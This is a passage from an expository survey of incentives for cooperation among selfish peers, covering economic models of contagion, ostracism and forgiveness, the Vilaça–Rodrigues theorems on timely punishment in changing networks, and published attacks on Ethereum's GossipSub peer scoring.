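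Amnesties help much less against a permanent defector, a trader that never sends, perhaps because its machine is broken. Such a trader starts a new infection in the first round after every amnesty. Ellison acknowledged that with one such "crazy" player, "contagious strategies would not support cooperation".

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that in large anonymous communities no other strategy solves the problem. A selfish trader can always imitate the permanent defectors, which makes the community look as if it had one more of them. If the traders don't know how many defectors to expect, they can't react very differently to 101 than to 100, so a trader loses little by imitating them. This holds however patient the traders are, and even if everyone learns who cheated, as long as they can't recognize the cheat when they next meet.

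The result depends on how uncertain the number of defectors is. If each trader in a very large community has the same small, independent chance of being a defector, and *n* defectors are expected, the two situations differ by about 1/√(2π*n*). With the payoffs above, selfish traders can send at most about five times that fraction of the time. This limit is 20 per cent for 100 expected defectors and 2 per cent for 10,000. For a single expected defector, the limit exceeds 100 per cent, so it has no effect. The theorem also does not apply if everyone knows the exact number of defectors, because an imitator would then stand out.

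Sugaya and Wolitzky suggested in an earlier paper, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), that communities could split into smaller groups, though they would lose some worthwhile trades.

### The silent victim

If traders do recognize one another, they can exclude the cheat and keep trading among themselves. But they have to find out who cheated, and usually only the victim can tell them. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, ask whether the victim will report the cheat.

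In the model, every pair of traders meets at random times, unseen by the others. Before trading, partners can tell each other about past dealings. They can conceal a dealing but can't invent or alter one, as if each carried a log of signed receipts. They also choose how much to trade. If both put in effort *a*, each gets *a*, while a trader that shirks when its partner works gets *a* + *a*². Larger trades are worth more but also more tempting to cheat on.

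Let *m* be the value of all future meetings with one partner, compared with one such meeting today. (If partners meet at rate λ and discount the future at rate *r*, *m* is λ/*r*.) Two traders who rely only on each other will cooperate as long as

*a* + *a*² ≤ *a* + *ma*, or *a* ≤ *m*.

Now suppose there are three traders, Ann, Bob and Carol, and *m* is 1. How much effort Ann will put into a trade with Bob depends on what happens if she cheats him:

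| If Ann cheats Bob | Highest effort she will keep to |
|---|---|
| Only Bob stops trading with her | 1 |
| Bob and Carol both stop, and Ann can't hide what she did | 2 |
| Both stop, but Carol has to hear it from Bob | 1.25 |

The last figure is lower than 2 because Ann might reach Carol before Bob does and cheat her too. It also depends on Bob telling Carol that Ann cheated him. Suppose Ann has cheated Bob, and he now meets Carol, who doesn't know. If he tells her, they both exclude Ann for good. Carol then knows that Bob can lose only his trade with her, so she trusts him with an effort of only 1. That is worth 1 to him today and another 1 in the future, for a total of 2. If he says nothing, Carol puts in 1.25 as usual, and he can cheat her for 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.81. Bob therefore keeps quiet and cheats Carol.

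Ali and Miller prove that, because of this problem, no arrangement based on permanent exclusion gives traders more than each pair could achieve alone, however many traders there are. This is because a trader who has been cheated by everyone except his present partner has only that partner left to lose, and the partner doesn't know it. Unless their trade is small enough for the two of them to enforce alone, he will hide what happened and cheat.

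PeerReview's signed logs wouldn't solve this by themselves, because the traders in the model already have perfect evidence and choose not to show it. Ann and Bob both want to keep Carol from finding out. PeerReview partly avoids the problem by having witnesses demand the log instead of waiting for a victim to volunteer it, but witnesses need their own reasons to do so.

### Why forgiveness gets victims to talk

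If the community will eventually readmit Ann, her victim, Bob, still has her future trade to lose. If he cheats Carol, the others will exclude him too, and he may still be excluded when Ann returns. He is therefore more trustworthy than if he had lost Ann's trade forever, and he can report her without Carol cutting back her trade with him.

Ali and Miller end each trader's exclusion at a random time, drawn separately for each trader. They prove that some such arrangement does better than permanent exclusion if *r* < 2λ(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of traders. If future meetings with a partner are worth as much as a meeting today (*m* = 1), four traders are enough to meet this condition. If they are worth only a tenth as much, it takes nine.

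Each offender's return has to be timed separately. If one amnesty released all offenders together, as Ellison's does, Bob could cheat Carol and return at the same time as Ann, and the arrangement would do no better than pairs acting alone. Offenders could also regain their place by working while an innocent partner shirks. Ali and Miller found an efficient arrangement of this sort for three traders, but they had trouble extending it to four or more, where some may not know who is guilty.

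Permanent exclusion can work if every meeting is public. A trader who refuses to show what happened at a known meeting reveals that he cheated, so he gains nothing by hiding it. Ali and Miller suggest that partners could file a signed, time-stamped notice before they meet, much as BAR-B's members file a "vow" with the group before making a request. But the partners must also be able to prove what happened at the meeting. If they can prove only that it took place, both will claim that it went well. This requirement is a serious limitation when the offence is withholding a message.

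Another remedy is to have the buyer pay first, as Ali and Miller (2022) show for a market of buyers and sellers in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*. The buyer then gains nothing by underpaying, because the seller can keep the goods. Nobody needs to guard against him, so he loses no trust by reporting a seller who cheated him. Permanent exclusion then supports as much trade as it would if everyone had to tell the truth, even when buyers have no proof. If both sides act at the same time, both can gain by cheating, and exclusion again adds nothing to what each pair can enforce alone. A customer who pays a storage provider in advance fits the first case, while two BitTorrent peers swapping pieces are closer to the second.

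### Partners who rarely meet again

In Ali and Miller's model, everyone is rational and every pair keeps meeting. Neither condition usually holds in large networks. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) models *N* traders, each with a small chance of being a permanent defector. Traders recognize and remember their partners but seldom meet the same one twice. They trade often, so they care about their future overall but not about their future with any one partner.

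The maximum size of the community depends on 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly the number of future rounds that matter to a trader. When δ is 0.99, that is 100 rounds.

| Recognize partners? | Talk before trading? | Permanent defectors? | Cooperation is possible if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | log *N* is small compared with 1/(1 − δ) |
| No | No | Yes, an uncertain number | The community is small |
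| Yes | No | Yes | *N* is small compared with 1/(1 − δ) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | log *N* is small compared with 1/(1 − δ) |

The theorems describe what happens as communities grow and traders become more patient, so they don't give an exact maximum size. For traders who recognize each other but don't talk, the payoffs used above allow a rough estimate. Each pair can treat its trade separately and end it for good after one act of withholding. A trader who cheats gains 1 now but loses 2 at every later meeting with that partner, and they meet about once every *N* − 1 rounds. A trader therefore does at least as well by cooperating if *N* − 1 is at most 2δ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.99, that allows about 200 traders.

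In a much larger community, strangers would have to punish the cheat. If traders can't communicate, each learns only one bit of information per round: whether its current partner sent or withheld. Keeping track of *N* individuals takes a number of bits, and therefore rounds, proportional to *N*. By the time the community has worked out who cheated, the punishment is too far in the future to deter anyone. A few extra bits per round make no difference in a large enough community. But if each trader could look up its current partner's standing, even an infinite community could cooperate. EigenTrust's score managers offer such a service, provided that peers report honestly to them.

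That is unnecessary if traders can talk to each other. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's simplest scheme, every trader keeps a blacklist of those it believes have cheated a rational trader. Partners swap lists before each exchange, add any new names and withhold from anyone listed. The number of traders who know about an offence can double each round, so the news could reach a million traders in as few as 20 rounds. It takes longer in practice because informed traders sometimes meet each other, but the time still grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

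Bob has almost no reason to stay silent here, because excluding one trader out of thousands hardly changes what he has to lose, and what he reports about others doesn't affect how they treat him. But he is only indifferent about reporting, so he might not bother if it took even a little effort. The old problem also returns in the unlikely case that a trader finds almost everyone is a defector, because he then has few honest partners left and will cheat those too. The simple scheme is therefore only an approximate equilibrium. Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct an exact one, in which traders cooperate only after learning that enough others are rational, and the community excuses those who failed to learn this.

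Neither version fully allows for Byzantine peers. Permanent defectors in the model never send, but they communicate in a prescribed way, and Sugaya and Wolitzky note that rational traders' strategies might stop being optimal if defectors could say anything. A peer that filled its blacklist with honest names could do a lot of damage. The model also assumes that traders always see correctly whether their partner sent. On a network that loses messages, the simple scheme would put honest peers on everyone's blacklist and never remove them.

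Recognizing people doesn't always help, either. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) show in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* that a large group can't sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if some members never contribute, even if it can pay those who do. Seeding a file for a whole swarm is more like such a contribution than a trade between two peers.

### How people behave in the laboratory

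Laboratory studies of repeated games have mostly kept the same two people together. Camera and Casari (2009) instead put people in groups of four and paired them at random in each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each round had a 95 per cent chance of being followed by another, which was high enough for the threat of contagion to sustain full cooperation in theory.

Players who saw only the results of their own games, and didn't know whom they had played, cooperated about 60 per cent of the time. That is far more than if they had cared only about the current round, but well short of what the theory allows. Cooperation rose to about 80 per cent when everyone could see the group's past choices and who had made them. Showing the choices without identities brought no such improvement. Contagion should work better with that information, because everyone would learn of a defection at once. But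 the players disliked punishing the whole group for one member's defection and preferred to punish only the offender, as Ali and Miller's traders do.

In a group of four, a player meets each of the others every third round on average, so these rates may be a poor guide to networks in which partners hardly ever meet again. The computer also displayed the records automatically, so nobody had to decide whether to report a cheat. The experiment therefore did not test whether real victims would keep quiet as Bob does.

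## Exchange in changing networks: when punishment can arrive in time

The traders in the economic models know something about whom they will meet, even if only that all partners are equally likely. Peers on a real network may know much less. Phones that swap messages by short-range radio meet whichever phones come near, and a peer-to-peer program may change its neighbours from one minute to the next. Vilaça and Rodrigues ask which changing networks let selfish peers cooperate in every exchange when they can't predict their future partners.

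### A schedule of meetings that nobody controls

In the model, an adversary decides before the first round which peers will be neighbours in each round. The adversary stands for everything outside the peers' control, such as people's movements. The peers know some general limits on its choices, for example that the network will never split in two. Because it chooses in advance, the adversary can't react to the peers' messages. If it could, it could keep a cheat away from everyone who had heard about the cheating.

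A peer may have several neighbours in a round. It knows who they are before it sends anything, and nobody else sees what passes between them. It can treat each neighbour in one of three ways:

- It can cooperate by sending the data the neighbour wants, along with reports about other peers.
- It can withhold, which means sending nothing.
- It can punish actively by sending something that harms the neighbour, such as garbage in place of the data.

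The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, except that receiving a message may now cost α. Data are still worth β to the receiver, and sending still costs 1.

In two respects, the model assumes much easier conditions than real networks provide. Every message arrives in the round in which a peer sends it, so a missing message always means that a peer withheld it. No peer crashes or is Byzantine, so every peer tries only to maximize its own benefit minus cost.

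Vilaça and Rodrigues require more than a Nash equilibrium, which can rest on empty threats, such as a punishment that would hurt the punisher too much to carry out. They require that no peer can gain by departing from the protocol at any point, even after someone has broken it. This must hold for every network the adversary may have chosen, so a peer would still follow the protocol if it knew the full schedule of future meetings. Wong and colleagues proved that this freedom from regret is impossible when peers are unsure what Byzantine peers will do. Here the peers are unsure only about the network, and it is sometimes possible.

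### A cheat who stays ahead of the news

Suppose A withholds from B in round 1. B can tell C about it, but whether C can punish A depends on the order of the meetings.

| Round | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A meets B | A meets B |
| 2 | B meets C | A meets C |
| 3 | A meets C | B meets C |

The same three pairs meet in both networks. In network 1, C has heard about A by the time they meet, but in network 2, C hears one round too late.

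A later meeting is a "punishment opportunity" if news from the victim could have reached the cheat's new partner by then without passing through the cheat. A second meeting with the victim counts too. Networks allow *timely punishments* if there is some fixed number ρ such that a punishment opportunity follows every meeting in fewer than ρ rounds. Vilaça and Rodrigues prove that without timely punishments, no protocol can make selfish peers cooperate in every exchange. The proof runs as follows:

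1. Suppose there is such a protocol, but the networks don't allow timely punishments. Then, however large ρ is, the adversary can choose a network in which A meets B and afterwards meets nobody who could have heard from B for at least ρ rounds.
2. A withholds from B, which saves 1. From then on it acts exactly as it would have acted if it had sent the message. Vilaça and Rodrigues call this an evasive strategy.
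3. Everyone A meets before the news can catch up sees just what an honest A would have shown them, and treats A accordingly. A's payoffs in those rounds don't change.
4. After that, the others may punish A as harshly as they can. If *y* is the largest possible difference between two payoffs in one exchange and there are *n* peers, A loses at most *yn* in each round. At the time of the offence, all these losses together are worth at most δ^ρ · *yn*/(1 − δ).

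If that amount is below 1, A gains by withholding. Since δ is less than 1, a long enough delay always brings it below 1, so greater patience only lengthens the delay that A needs. (The published proof leaves out the factor *n* when it chooses ρ, although its last line needs it. Choosing a larger ρ repairs this.)

With β = 3 and α = 0, payoffs range from −1 to 3, so *y* is 4. Among ten peers, a penalty deters nobody if it starts 57 or more rounds after the cheating when δ is 0.9, or 826 or more rounds after it when δ is 0.99. Both figures assume that the cheat would lose the maximum in ten exchanges per round forever. Realistic penalties are smaller, so they must start much sooner to deter anyone. For example, if the cheat stands to lose a single delivery worth 3 and δ is 0.9, the loss must come within ten rounds.

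*Sustaining Cooperation in Dependable Systems* (Vilaça, 2016), a doctoral thesis that reworks these results, refines the condition for exchanges that take several messages. The partner that sends last can withhold its message without losing anything in that exchange, while a partner that stops earlier may lose the rest of it. It is therefore necessary only that at least one partner face a timely punishment. If both send at the same moment, both must face one. The thesis leaves open whether the weaker condition is also sufficient for exchanges with several steps.

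### Does BitTorrent fail the test?

Vilaça and Rodrigues argue that some networks formed by BitTorrent users don't allow timely punishment, because people often exchange files with those who share their tastes but only occasionally with others. If a jazz fan withholds files from a film fan, the film fan may never be able to warn other jazz fans, who are the only people likely to deal with the cheat soon.

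This is plausible, but they give no measurements. Within a single swarm it is probably wrong for most exchanges, because two neighbours often stay connected through many of BitTorrent's ten-second reviews, and the victim can punish the cheat directly by choking it. Across swarms, the measurements by Piatek and colleagues suggest that a single intermediary links most pairs of users. These measurements don't settle the matter, because such a link may come from a transfer months ago, and the theorem is about whether news can travel along it before the cheat's next few meetings.

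Vilaça also notes that a model in which peers choose their neighbours would suit BitTorrent better, because its users build their network themselves. Letting peers choose wouldn't necessarily help honest users, because a cheat could then avoid partners who have heard about its cheating.

Even if the claim is right, BitTorrent peers might still cooperate in most exchanges. The theorem rules out only protocols under which they cooperate in *every* exchange, which is why one meeting without a timely punishment is enough for it to apply.

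### Penance when the data are valuable

Vilaça and Rodrigues can make peers cooperate if punishments can arrive in time and the benefit of receiving data far exceeds the cost of sending them. Tit-for-tat between pairs isn't enough, because a cheat may never meet its victim again. Even when they do meet again, it can be too weak to deter cheating. In *On the Effectiveness of Punishments in a Repeated Epidemic Dissemination Game*, Vilaça and Rodrigues (2013) studied which benefit-to-cost ratios let punishments sustain gossip. According to the thesis, they found that direct reciprocity doesn't deter cheats when gossip is very reliable. A peer that gets the same data from several others presumably loses little if one of them stops sending.

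The protocol for valuable exchanges therefore spreads accusations. In each round, two neighbours go through three steps:

1. They swap their reports of who has withheld during the last ρ rounds. Each also tells the other how many accusations it holds against it.
2. Each sends one penance message, which costs it π, for every accusation its partner holds.
3. If both have done all this, they send each other the data.

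A peer that expected data in step 3 and got none makes a new accusation. The accusation lapses after ρ rounds. Withholding from several neighbours in the same round counts as one offence.

The protocol works for sufficiently patient peers under two conditions. The data must be worth more than 1 + α + ρπ, so that even a peer that offended in each of the last ρ rounds would rather do its penance than go without. Each penance must exceed *n*, because a peer that withholds from all its neighbours at once can save nearly that much and may meet only one informed peer before the accusation expires.

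With ten peers, a ρ of 5, a π of 11 and no cost for receiving, β (the value of the data) must exceed 56, compared with the 3 used in the other examples. The peers must also be patient enough that a penance of 11 up to five rounds away outweighs a saving of 10 now. This requires 11δ⁵ ≥ 10, so δ must be at least about 0.981. Raising π to 20 lowers the minimum δ to 0.871, but β must then exceed 101.

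Unlike victims in the trading communities, a victim here has no reason to keep quiet, because the cheat does its penance and goes on trading, and the victim's report doesn't affect how others treat the victim. Peers also ignore what their partners say about themselves, so a cheat can't clear its own record.

The assumption that receiving is free matters because a punisher has to download the penances it demands. If downloading them were a burden, the punisher might prefer to ignore an accusation. BAR-B handled the same problem by not making the peer that reports lateness receive the resulting penance.

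### Sending the keys last

Few data are worth 56 times the cost of sending them. Vilaça and Rodrigues lower this requirement by using delayed gratification, a method from BAR Gossip. Neighbours send their encrypted data with the reports in step 1, do their penances in step 2, and send the keys in step 3.

A peer can then withhold only the key, which costs so little to send that a tiny penance deters cheating. In this version, an offender owes *n* small penances for each accusation. Each penance must cost more than a key, and β must exceed 1 + *n*ρπ.

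Suppose that sending a key costs a thousandth as much as the whole exchange, and a penance costs 10 per cent more than a key. With ten peers and a ρ of 5, β now has to exceed only 1.055. The peers need the same patience as before, a δ of about 0.981, because the penance is still 10 per cent larger than the saving.

The designers also no longer need to know exactly what the data are worth, because they can make a penance longer than a key and much shorter than the data. According to the thesis, accusations travel only one step per round in this version, so the network must let them reach a punisher in time at that slower pace.

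A peer also has to do its penance before it can tell whether the encrypted message contains real data. It can rely on a selfish partner to send real data, since sending garbage of the same length would save that partner nothing. It couldn't rely on a malicious partner, because this scheme, unlike BAR Gossip, has no auditor.

### Why silence is a poor punishment

Many exchanges don't leave time for three steps, and receiving a large file usually takes resources. Vilaça and Rodrigues therefore also look for protocols in which neighbours send each other one message simultaneously and β need only exceed 1 + α. These protocols can't use penances, so a peer can punish its neighbour only through what it sends or fails to send.

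The obvious punishment is to send the offender nothing. Tit-for-tat and most proofs of folk theorems use this punishment, because a peer that expects to receive nothing has no reason to send anything either. On a changing network, however, the offender may not know whether its partner has heard about the offence. In an example with five peers, each peer can see only its own neighbours, and A withholds from B in round 1.

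| Round | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A meets B | A meets B |
| 2 | B meets D | B meets C |
| 3 | A meets C and D | A meets C and D |

In network 1, D has heard about A's offence, and only D can punish A in time. Suppose the protocol requires A and D to send each other nothing in round 3. A can't tell which network it is in, so it must also send D nothing in network 2, where D knows of no offence and sees only that A has withheld from it.

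From then on in network 2, A stands between B and C on one side and D and E on the other, so news can cross only through A. The protocol fails whether or not D and E later punish A for not sending D the message. If they do, A would have done better to send it and tell D's side nothing about B, so A would break the protocol by cooperating. If they don't, A can withhold from D without being punished, even when it never cheated B.

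Silence also stops accusations from spreading. Suppose A has withheld from both B and C. B then meets C, and later C meets A, which is C's only chance to punish A in time. C is supposed to punish A by sending nothing. If B withholds from C when they meet, C's accusation can reach those who might punish B only through A. Because C stays silent towards A, the accusation never reaches them, and B can cheat safely. The protocol could require C to break its silence whenever it has something to report. But C would then gain by pretending that B had behaved, because it would avoid the effort of sending a message and nobody could find out.

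Vilaça and Rodrigues don't prove that punishing by silence can never work. They expect that a protocol using it would have to tell many such situations apart, which might take more memory than a peer has. BAR-B's members punish by silence, but each has a direct link to every other member, so no accusation depends on a single pair continuing to communicate.

Vilaça's thesis also rules out punishing an offender by demanding ever larger uploads. A peer that ignored each demand would soon owe more than its connection could carry, and the others would have nothing left to threaten it with.

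This leaves garbage of the same length as the data. The punished peer must still send its own data, so peers can always treat silence as a new offence. Peers send reports with the garbage, as they would with real data. Punishing takes exactly as much effort as cooperating, so the punisher has no reason to punish too often or too seldom. The drawback is that garbage uses as much of the network's capacity as real data would.

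### When two peers punish the same offence

Timely punishment is no longer enough in these one-message exchanges, because several peers may punish the same offence without knowing about one another. In the following example, A withholds from B in round 1, and a punishment can arrive in time only in round 3.

| Round | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A meets B | A meets B | A meets B |
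| 2 | B meets C | B meets C | B meets C |
| 3 | A meets B | A meets C | A meets B and C |

A saved 1 by withholding, and each load of garbage it receives deprives it of a delivery worth β. If β is barely above 1, A is deterred only if it is certain to be punished at least once. B must therefore punish A in network 1, and C must do so in network 2. In network 3, B sees the same thing as in network 1 and C sees the same thing as in network 2, so both punish A, and it loses two deliveries for one offence.

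Excessive punishment can weaken deterrence because it uses up threats. Suppose A keeps withholding and such situations keep arising. Each time A has one meeting in a round and withholds in it, it earns at least two new punishments, but the meeting can use up at most one old one, so the backlog grows by at least one. The number of meetings in the coming rounds is limited, and once A expects garbage in all of them, it loses nothing by offending again.

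Vilaça and Rodrigues call the missing condition *eventual distinguishability*. From some round onwards, peers that could punish the same offence must be able to tell their situations apart well enough to avoid this excess. They prove that the condition is necessary for any protocol that punishes with messages of fixed length and ends every punishment within a fixed time. Protocols with no such time limit need a slightly weaker condition, because they can tolerate problem rounds that keep occurring as long as there are ever longer stretches without them.

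The result depends on requiring one protocol to work for every β above 1 + α. If the designers knew β was 3, B and C could each punish A with probability one half. A would then expect to lose 1.5 in networks 1 and 2, which is enough to deter it if δ is at least about 0.82. In network 3, A would expect one punishment instead of two.

### Connected networks

Two further conditions let punishers coordinate for any β. Peers must know how many neighbours each of their neighbours has in the current round. In every round, the network must also stay connected if any one peer is removed, so that a cheat can never be the only link between two groups, as A was.

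On such a network, news of an offence reaches at least one more peer in every round, whatever the offender does, so everyone else knows it in fewer than *n* rounds. The protocol waits that long so that all possible punishers have the same information, then divides the punishments among them. If an offender with *d* neighbours is due *x* punishments, each neighbour sends it garbage with probability *x*/*d*, or with certainty if *x* is larger than *d*.

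For example, among ten peers, A withholds from two neighbours in round 5. In round 15 it has four neighbours, and each punishes it with probability one half, so A expects to lose two deliveries. If it has only one neighbour in round 15, that neighbour sends it garbage with certainty, and the other punishment is postponed until round 25.

A peer can have at most *n* − 1 pending punishments, so it receives them all within *n*² rounds, or 100 rounds for ten peers. The protocol must deter even a peer with the longest backlog from offending again, so guaranteeing cooperation among ten peers requires a δ of about 0.989 when β is 3. A peer with no pending punishments would be punished after ten rounds, so a δ of 0.896 is enough to deter it.

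Peers that don't know each other's number of neighbours could ask, but an offender has a reason to exaggerate. If A has one neighbour and one punishment to come, A is certain to get garbage. By claiming nine neighbours, A reduces the probability of getting garbage to one ninth and gains 2.67 on average when β is 3. The others later discover the lie from their reports and punish A, which then loses 3. That loss is enough to deter the lie alone, but not if A can also save 1 by withholding its data in the same exchange. Vilaça and Rodrigues again have the peers send encrypted data first and keys last, so A can still withhold only a key. A punisher in this version sends a wrong key instead of garbage.

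The reports take up a lot of space. Each message has to carry about *n*³ of them, one for each pair of peers in each of the last *n* rounds. With 100 peers, that is about a million reports, or 250 KB at two bits each, roughly the size of a BitTorrent piece.

The reports take far less space if peers mostly meet the neighbours of their recent neighbours, as people in social networks tend to. If news about a peer reaches its next neighbours within ρ rounds, and each peer hears from at most *c* others in that time, about ρ*c*² reports are enough. With a ρ of 5 and a *c* of 20, that is 2,000, however many peers there are. Because messages must still have a fixed length, as in BAR-B, a cheat could invent reports to crowd out the accusations against it, so peers have to sign what they report.

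Vilaça and Rodrigues present their theorem as a theoretical foundation for the experiments with BAR Gossip, FlightPath and LiFTinG. The theorem shows that some protocol can make selfish peers cooperate on a connected network of this kind, but not that these three do, since none of them spreads accusations or shares out punishments in this way. According to the thesis, all peers in BAR Gossip and FlightPath have the same number of neighbours, so that number is known. But peers in BAR Gossip can't predict one another's choice of partner, so the number of partners a peer has in a given round varies and others can't work it out beforehand.

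### Lost messages, crashes and lies

All these theorems assume that a missing message proves the sender defected, at least to the peer that expected it. Vilaça believes that lost messages and crashes would be easy to add, but the thesis doesn't prove this, and it leaves Byzantine peers to future work.

A rough calculation supports some of this optimism about lost messages. In the protocol for connected networks, a lost message looks like an offence, and the innocent sender later loses one delivery. This punishment doesn't provoke retaliation, as it would under tit-for-tat, because sending garbage isn't an offence. If the network loses 1 per cent of messages and β is 3, an honest peer's average payoff per exchange falls from 2 to about 1.94. Lost messages would do more harm in the protocol for valuable exchanges, since every informed neighbour demands its own penance for the same accusation.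 An honest peer with nine neighbours would face a false accusation about once every twelve rounds.

Crashes may be harder to handle. Another chapter of the thesis studies peers that must agree on one of their proposals, with each peer's proposal equally likely to win. These peers care only about the outcome, not the cost of messages. Vilaça proves that if peers may know in advance who will crash and when, no protocol is an equilibrium, even with a single crash.

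The argument relies on a peer that pretends not to have received a message. Suppose everybody prefers 0 except P, who proposes 1. If P crashes before sending anything, the others must settle on 0. If P never crashes, 1 must have some chance of being chosen. So as P sends more messages before crashing, one of them, say to Q, must be the first to give 1 a chance. Q prefers 0, so if P crashes just after sending that message, Q gains by claiming that it never came.

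Cooperation becomes possible again if peers have only reasonable expectations about who will crash, and at least two peers are sure to survive. The protocol excludes the proposals of peers that fall silent, so pretending to crash doesn't benefit a peer. A peer that falsely reports another's silence will probably contradict a peer that heard from the same sender. Peers that notice a contradiction abandon the agreement, an outcome all peers want to avoid. This check isn't available in a pairwise exchange because nobody else receives the message.

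Collusion is also an open problem. Vilaça and Rodrigues believe their results would extend to collusion if news could always travel around a whole group of colluders, not just around one cheat. They haven't proved this, and a larger group is harder for news to get around.

Malicious peers would defeat the protocol for connected networks as it stands. Peers tell one another how many punishments each of the others is still due, and keep the higher number when two reports differ. Other peers' punishments don't affect a selfish peer's own payoff, so it neither gains nor loses by lying about them. But a single malicious peer that reported the maximum for everyone else in every round could make all the others send one another garbage, even though none of them had ever withheld a message.

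## Ethereum: peer scores, deposits and withheld data

The Ethereum blockchain depends on its nodes to pass blocks and votes to one another. Each node privately scores its neighbours and uses the scores only to decide which ones to deal with, whereas the protocols for connected networks require peers to spread accusations to everybody. Some nodes also run validators, which vote on blocks and have locked up a deposit that the network can confiscate.

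### How a node scores its neighbours

Ethereum nodes exchange messages through GossipSub, a protocol from Protocol Labs. GossipSub sorts messages into topics, such as blocks or the votes of one group of validators. For each topic, a node keeps a "mesh" of about eight neighbours and forwards every new message to them in full. It sends its other neighbours only a list of the messages it has, and they can request any they lack. Nobody pays for forwarding, so a selfish node could save bandwidth by receiving messages without forwarding them.

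Each node therefore scores its neighbours on what it has itself observed. Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Model-Driven Analysis of Resilience of GossipSub to Attacks from Misbehaving Peers*, describe the components:

| Component | Effect | What the node counts |
|---|---|---|
| Time in mesh | Small reward | Time since the neighbour joined the mesh, up to a cap |
| First deliveries | Reward | New messages that the neighbour was among the first to deliver, up to a cap |
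| Delivery deficit | Penalty | The square of the shortfall below a minimum number of timely deliveries |
| Earlier failures | Penalty | Deficits from before the neighbour's removal |
| Invalid messages | Heavy penalty | Messages that fail the application's checks |
| Application score | Either | Whatever the application chooses |
| Shared address | Penalty | The square of the number of neighbours above a limit on one internet address |
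| Rule-breaking | Penalty | Rejoining too soon after removal, or announcing messages and not supplying them |

The node calculates the first five separately for each topic, weights and adds them, and may cap the total. It then adds the other three. Most counts shrink by a small percentage at regular intervals, so recent conduct matters more.

Suppose B has been in A's mesh for ten minutes, and there is only one topic. A's count of B's first deliveries stands at 100, and its count of B's timely deliveries is at the maximum of 400. Under the settings that Vyzovitis, Napora and colleagues (2020) tested in *Gossipsub-v1.1 Evaluation Report*, B's score is

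0.25 × (0.0027 × 600 + 0.664 × 100) = 17.0.

Here 0.25 is the weight of the topic, and the other two weights reward each second in the mesh and each first delivery.

If B sends one invalid message, it loses 0.25 × 99 = 24.75 points. Its score drops to −7.7, and A removes it from the mesh at the next check, within about a second.

If B only stops forwarding, it stays in A's mesh much longer. Its reward for first deliveries halves every 82 seconds, but the penalty for a deficit begins only when its count of timely deliveries falls below 10. That count shrinks by 0.3 per cent per second, so it takes more than 20 minutes to fall from 400 to 10. B's score turns negative after about 24 minutes. A might drop B sooner if A's mesh became too large, because A would then favour neighbours with higher scores.

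B could also avoid almost all of the penalty by delivering one message on time every 33 seconds. The test network carried 120 messages a second, so B would need to forward only about one in 4,000.

As a score falls, the node cuts off more contact. *GossipSub App Specific Score*, from the documentation of the Flow blockchain, describes the lower thresholds. The figures are from the 2020 tests:

| Score below | What the node does |
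|---|---|
| 0 | Removes the neighbour from its mesh |
| −4,000 | Ignores the neighbour's announcements and sends it none |
| −5,000 | Stops sending the neighbour its own new messages |
| −10,000 | Ignores everything the neighbour sends |

According to Vyzovitis and colleagues, a score can't reach −4,000 unless the neighbour sends invalid messages or the application marks it down. A neighbour that only withholds messages can therefore lose its place in the mesh, but the node will still listen to it.

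### Attacks on the scores

In the 2020 tests, 4,000 fake nodes attacked 1,000 honest ones, with 20 attacking connections for every honest one. Some attackers surrounded a single node or all the publishers. Others dropped messages at random, suppressed one victim's messages while forwarding everyone else's, or behaved well until they had built up good scores. The new version of GossipSub delivered every message. Even with 40 attacking connections for every honest one, 99 per cent of deliveries took at most 1.6 seconds. The previous version, which had no scores, lost messages in the most severe attacks and sometimes took tens of seconds to deliver others.

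Scores were only one of the new defences. Publishers also sent each new message to all their neighbours instead of just their mesh, and nodes announced messages to a quarter of their neighbours outside it. Messages could therefore get round attackers that no node had identified. Most of the tests lasted three minutes, which was too short for the deficit penalty to apply to a neighbour that had built up a high count.

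Least Authority, in its audit *Protocol Labs*, recommended more simulations, with more realistic network delays. *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) reports that the audit rated peer scoring high-risk. One concern was that attackers might use the scores to avoid detection or make honest nodes look unreliable.

Kumar and colleagues showed that attackers could avoid detection. They modelled GossipSub mathematically and used a theorem prover to search for misconduct that left the score positive. Under Ethereum's settings, a neighbour could make up for withholding in one topic by behaving well in others. In one example, it delivered almost nothing in two topics and scored −4.5 and −25 in them. Its scores in the other three were 22.21, 7.80 and 7.78, so its total was 8.29 and it kept its place in every mesh.

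The cap on topic scores also hid misconduct. A neighbour whose topic scores totalled 59.42 could let its count of timely block deliveries fall from 200 to 10 and still keep the capped score of 32.72.

In *Verification of GossipSub in ACL2s*, Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues (2023) simulated an attack using the map of an Ethereum test network. Two attackers cut six victims off from outside messages in chosen topics and kept positive scores indefinitely. Filecoin, a storage network that also uses GossipSub, passed all of the researchers' tests, but only because it had switched off the penalty for delivering too few messages. The paper reports that the developers of GossipSub, Filecoin and Ethereum confirmed the attacks. The official vulnerability entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2022-47547* (2022), rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10, a medium severity.

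The penalty for delivering too few messages can also affect honest nodes. Li, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Gossip Protocols in Modern Blockchains*, simulated GossipSub with the 2020 settings but only one message every 100 seconds. In networks of up to 200 nodes, coverage fell to nearly 10 per cent without any attacker, because nodes kept removing honest neighbours until they had none left. At that message rate, even a neighbour that delivered every message first would never have a count above 4, well below the minimum of 10.

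In another test, a third of the nodes dropped between a tenth and a half of all messages, and their scores hardly changed. Some of the dropped messages reached only 65 or 66 per cent of nodes, just short of the two thirds that must agree on a block. But only about 67 per cent of the nodes were honest, so nearly all the honest nodes still got the messages.

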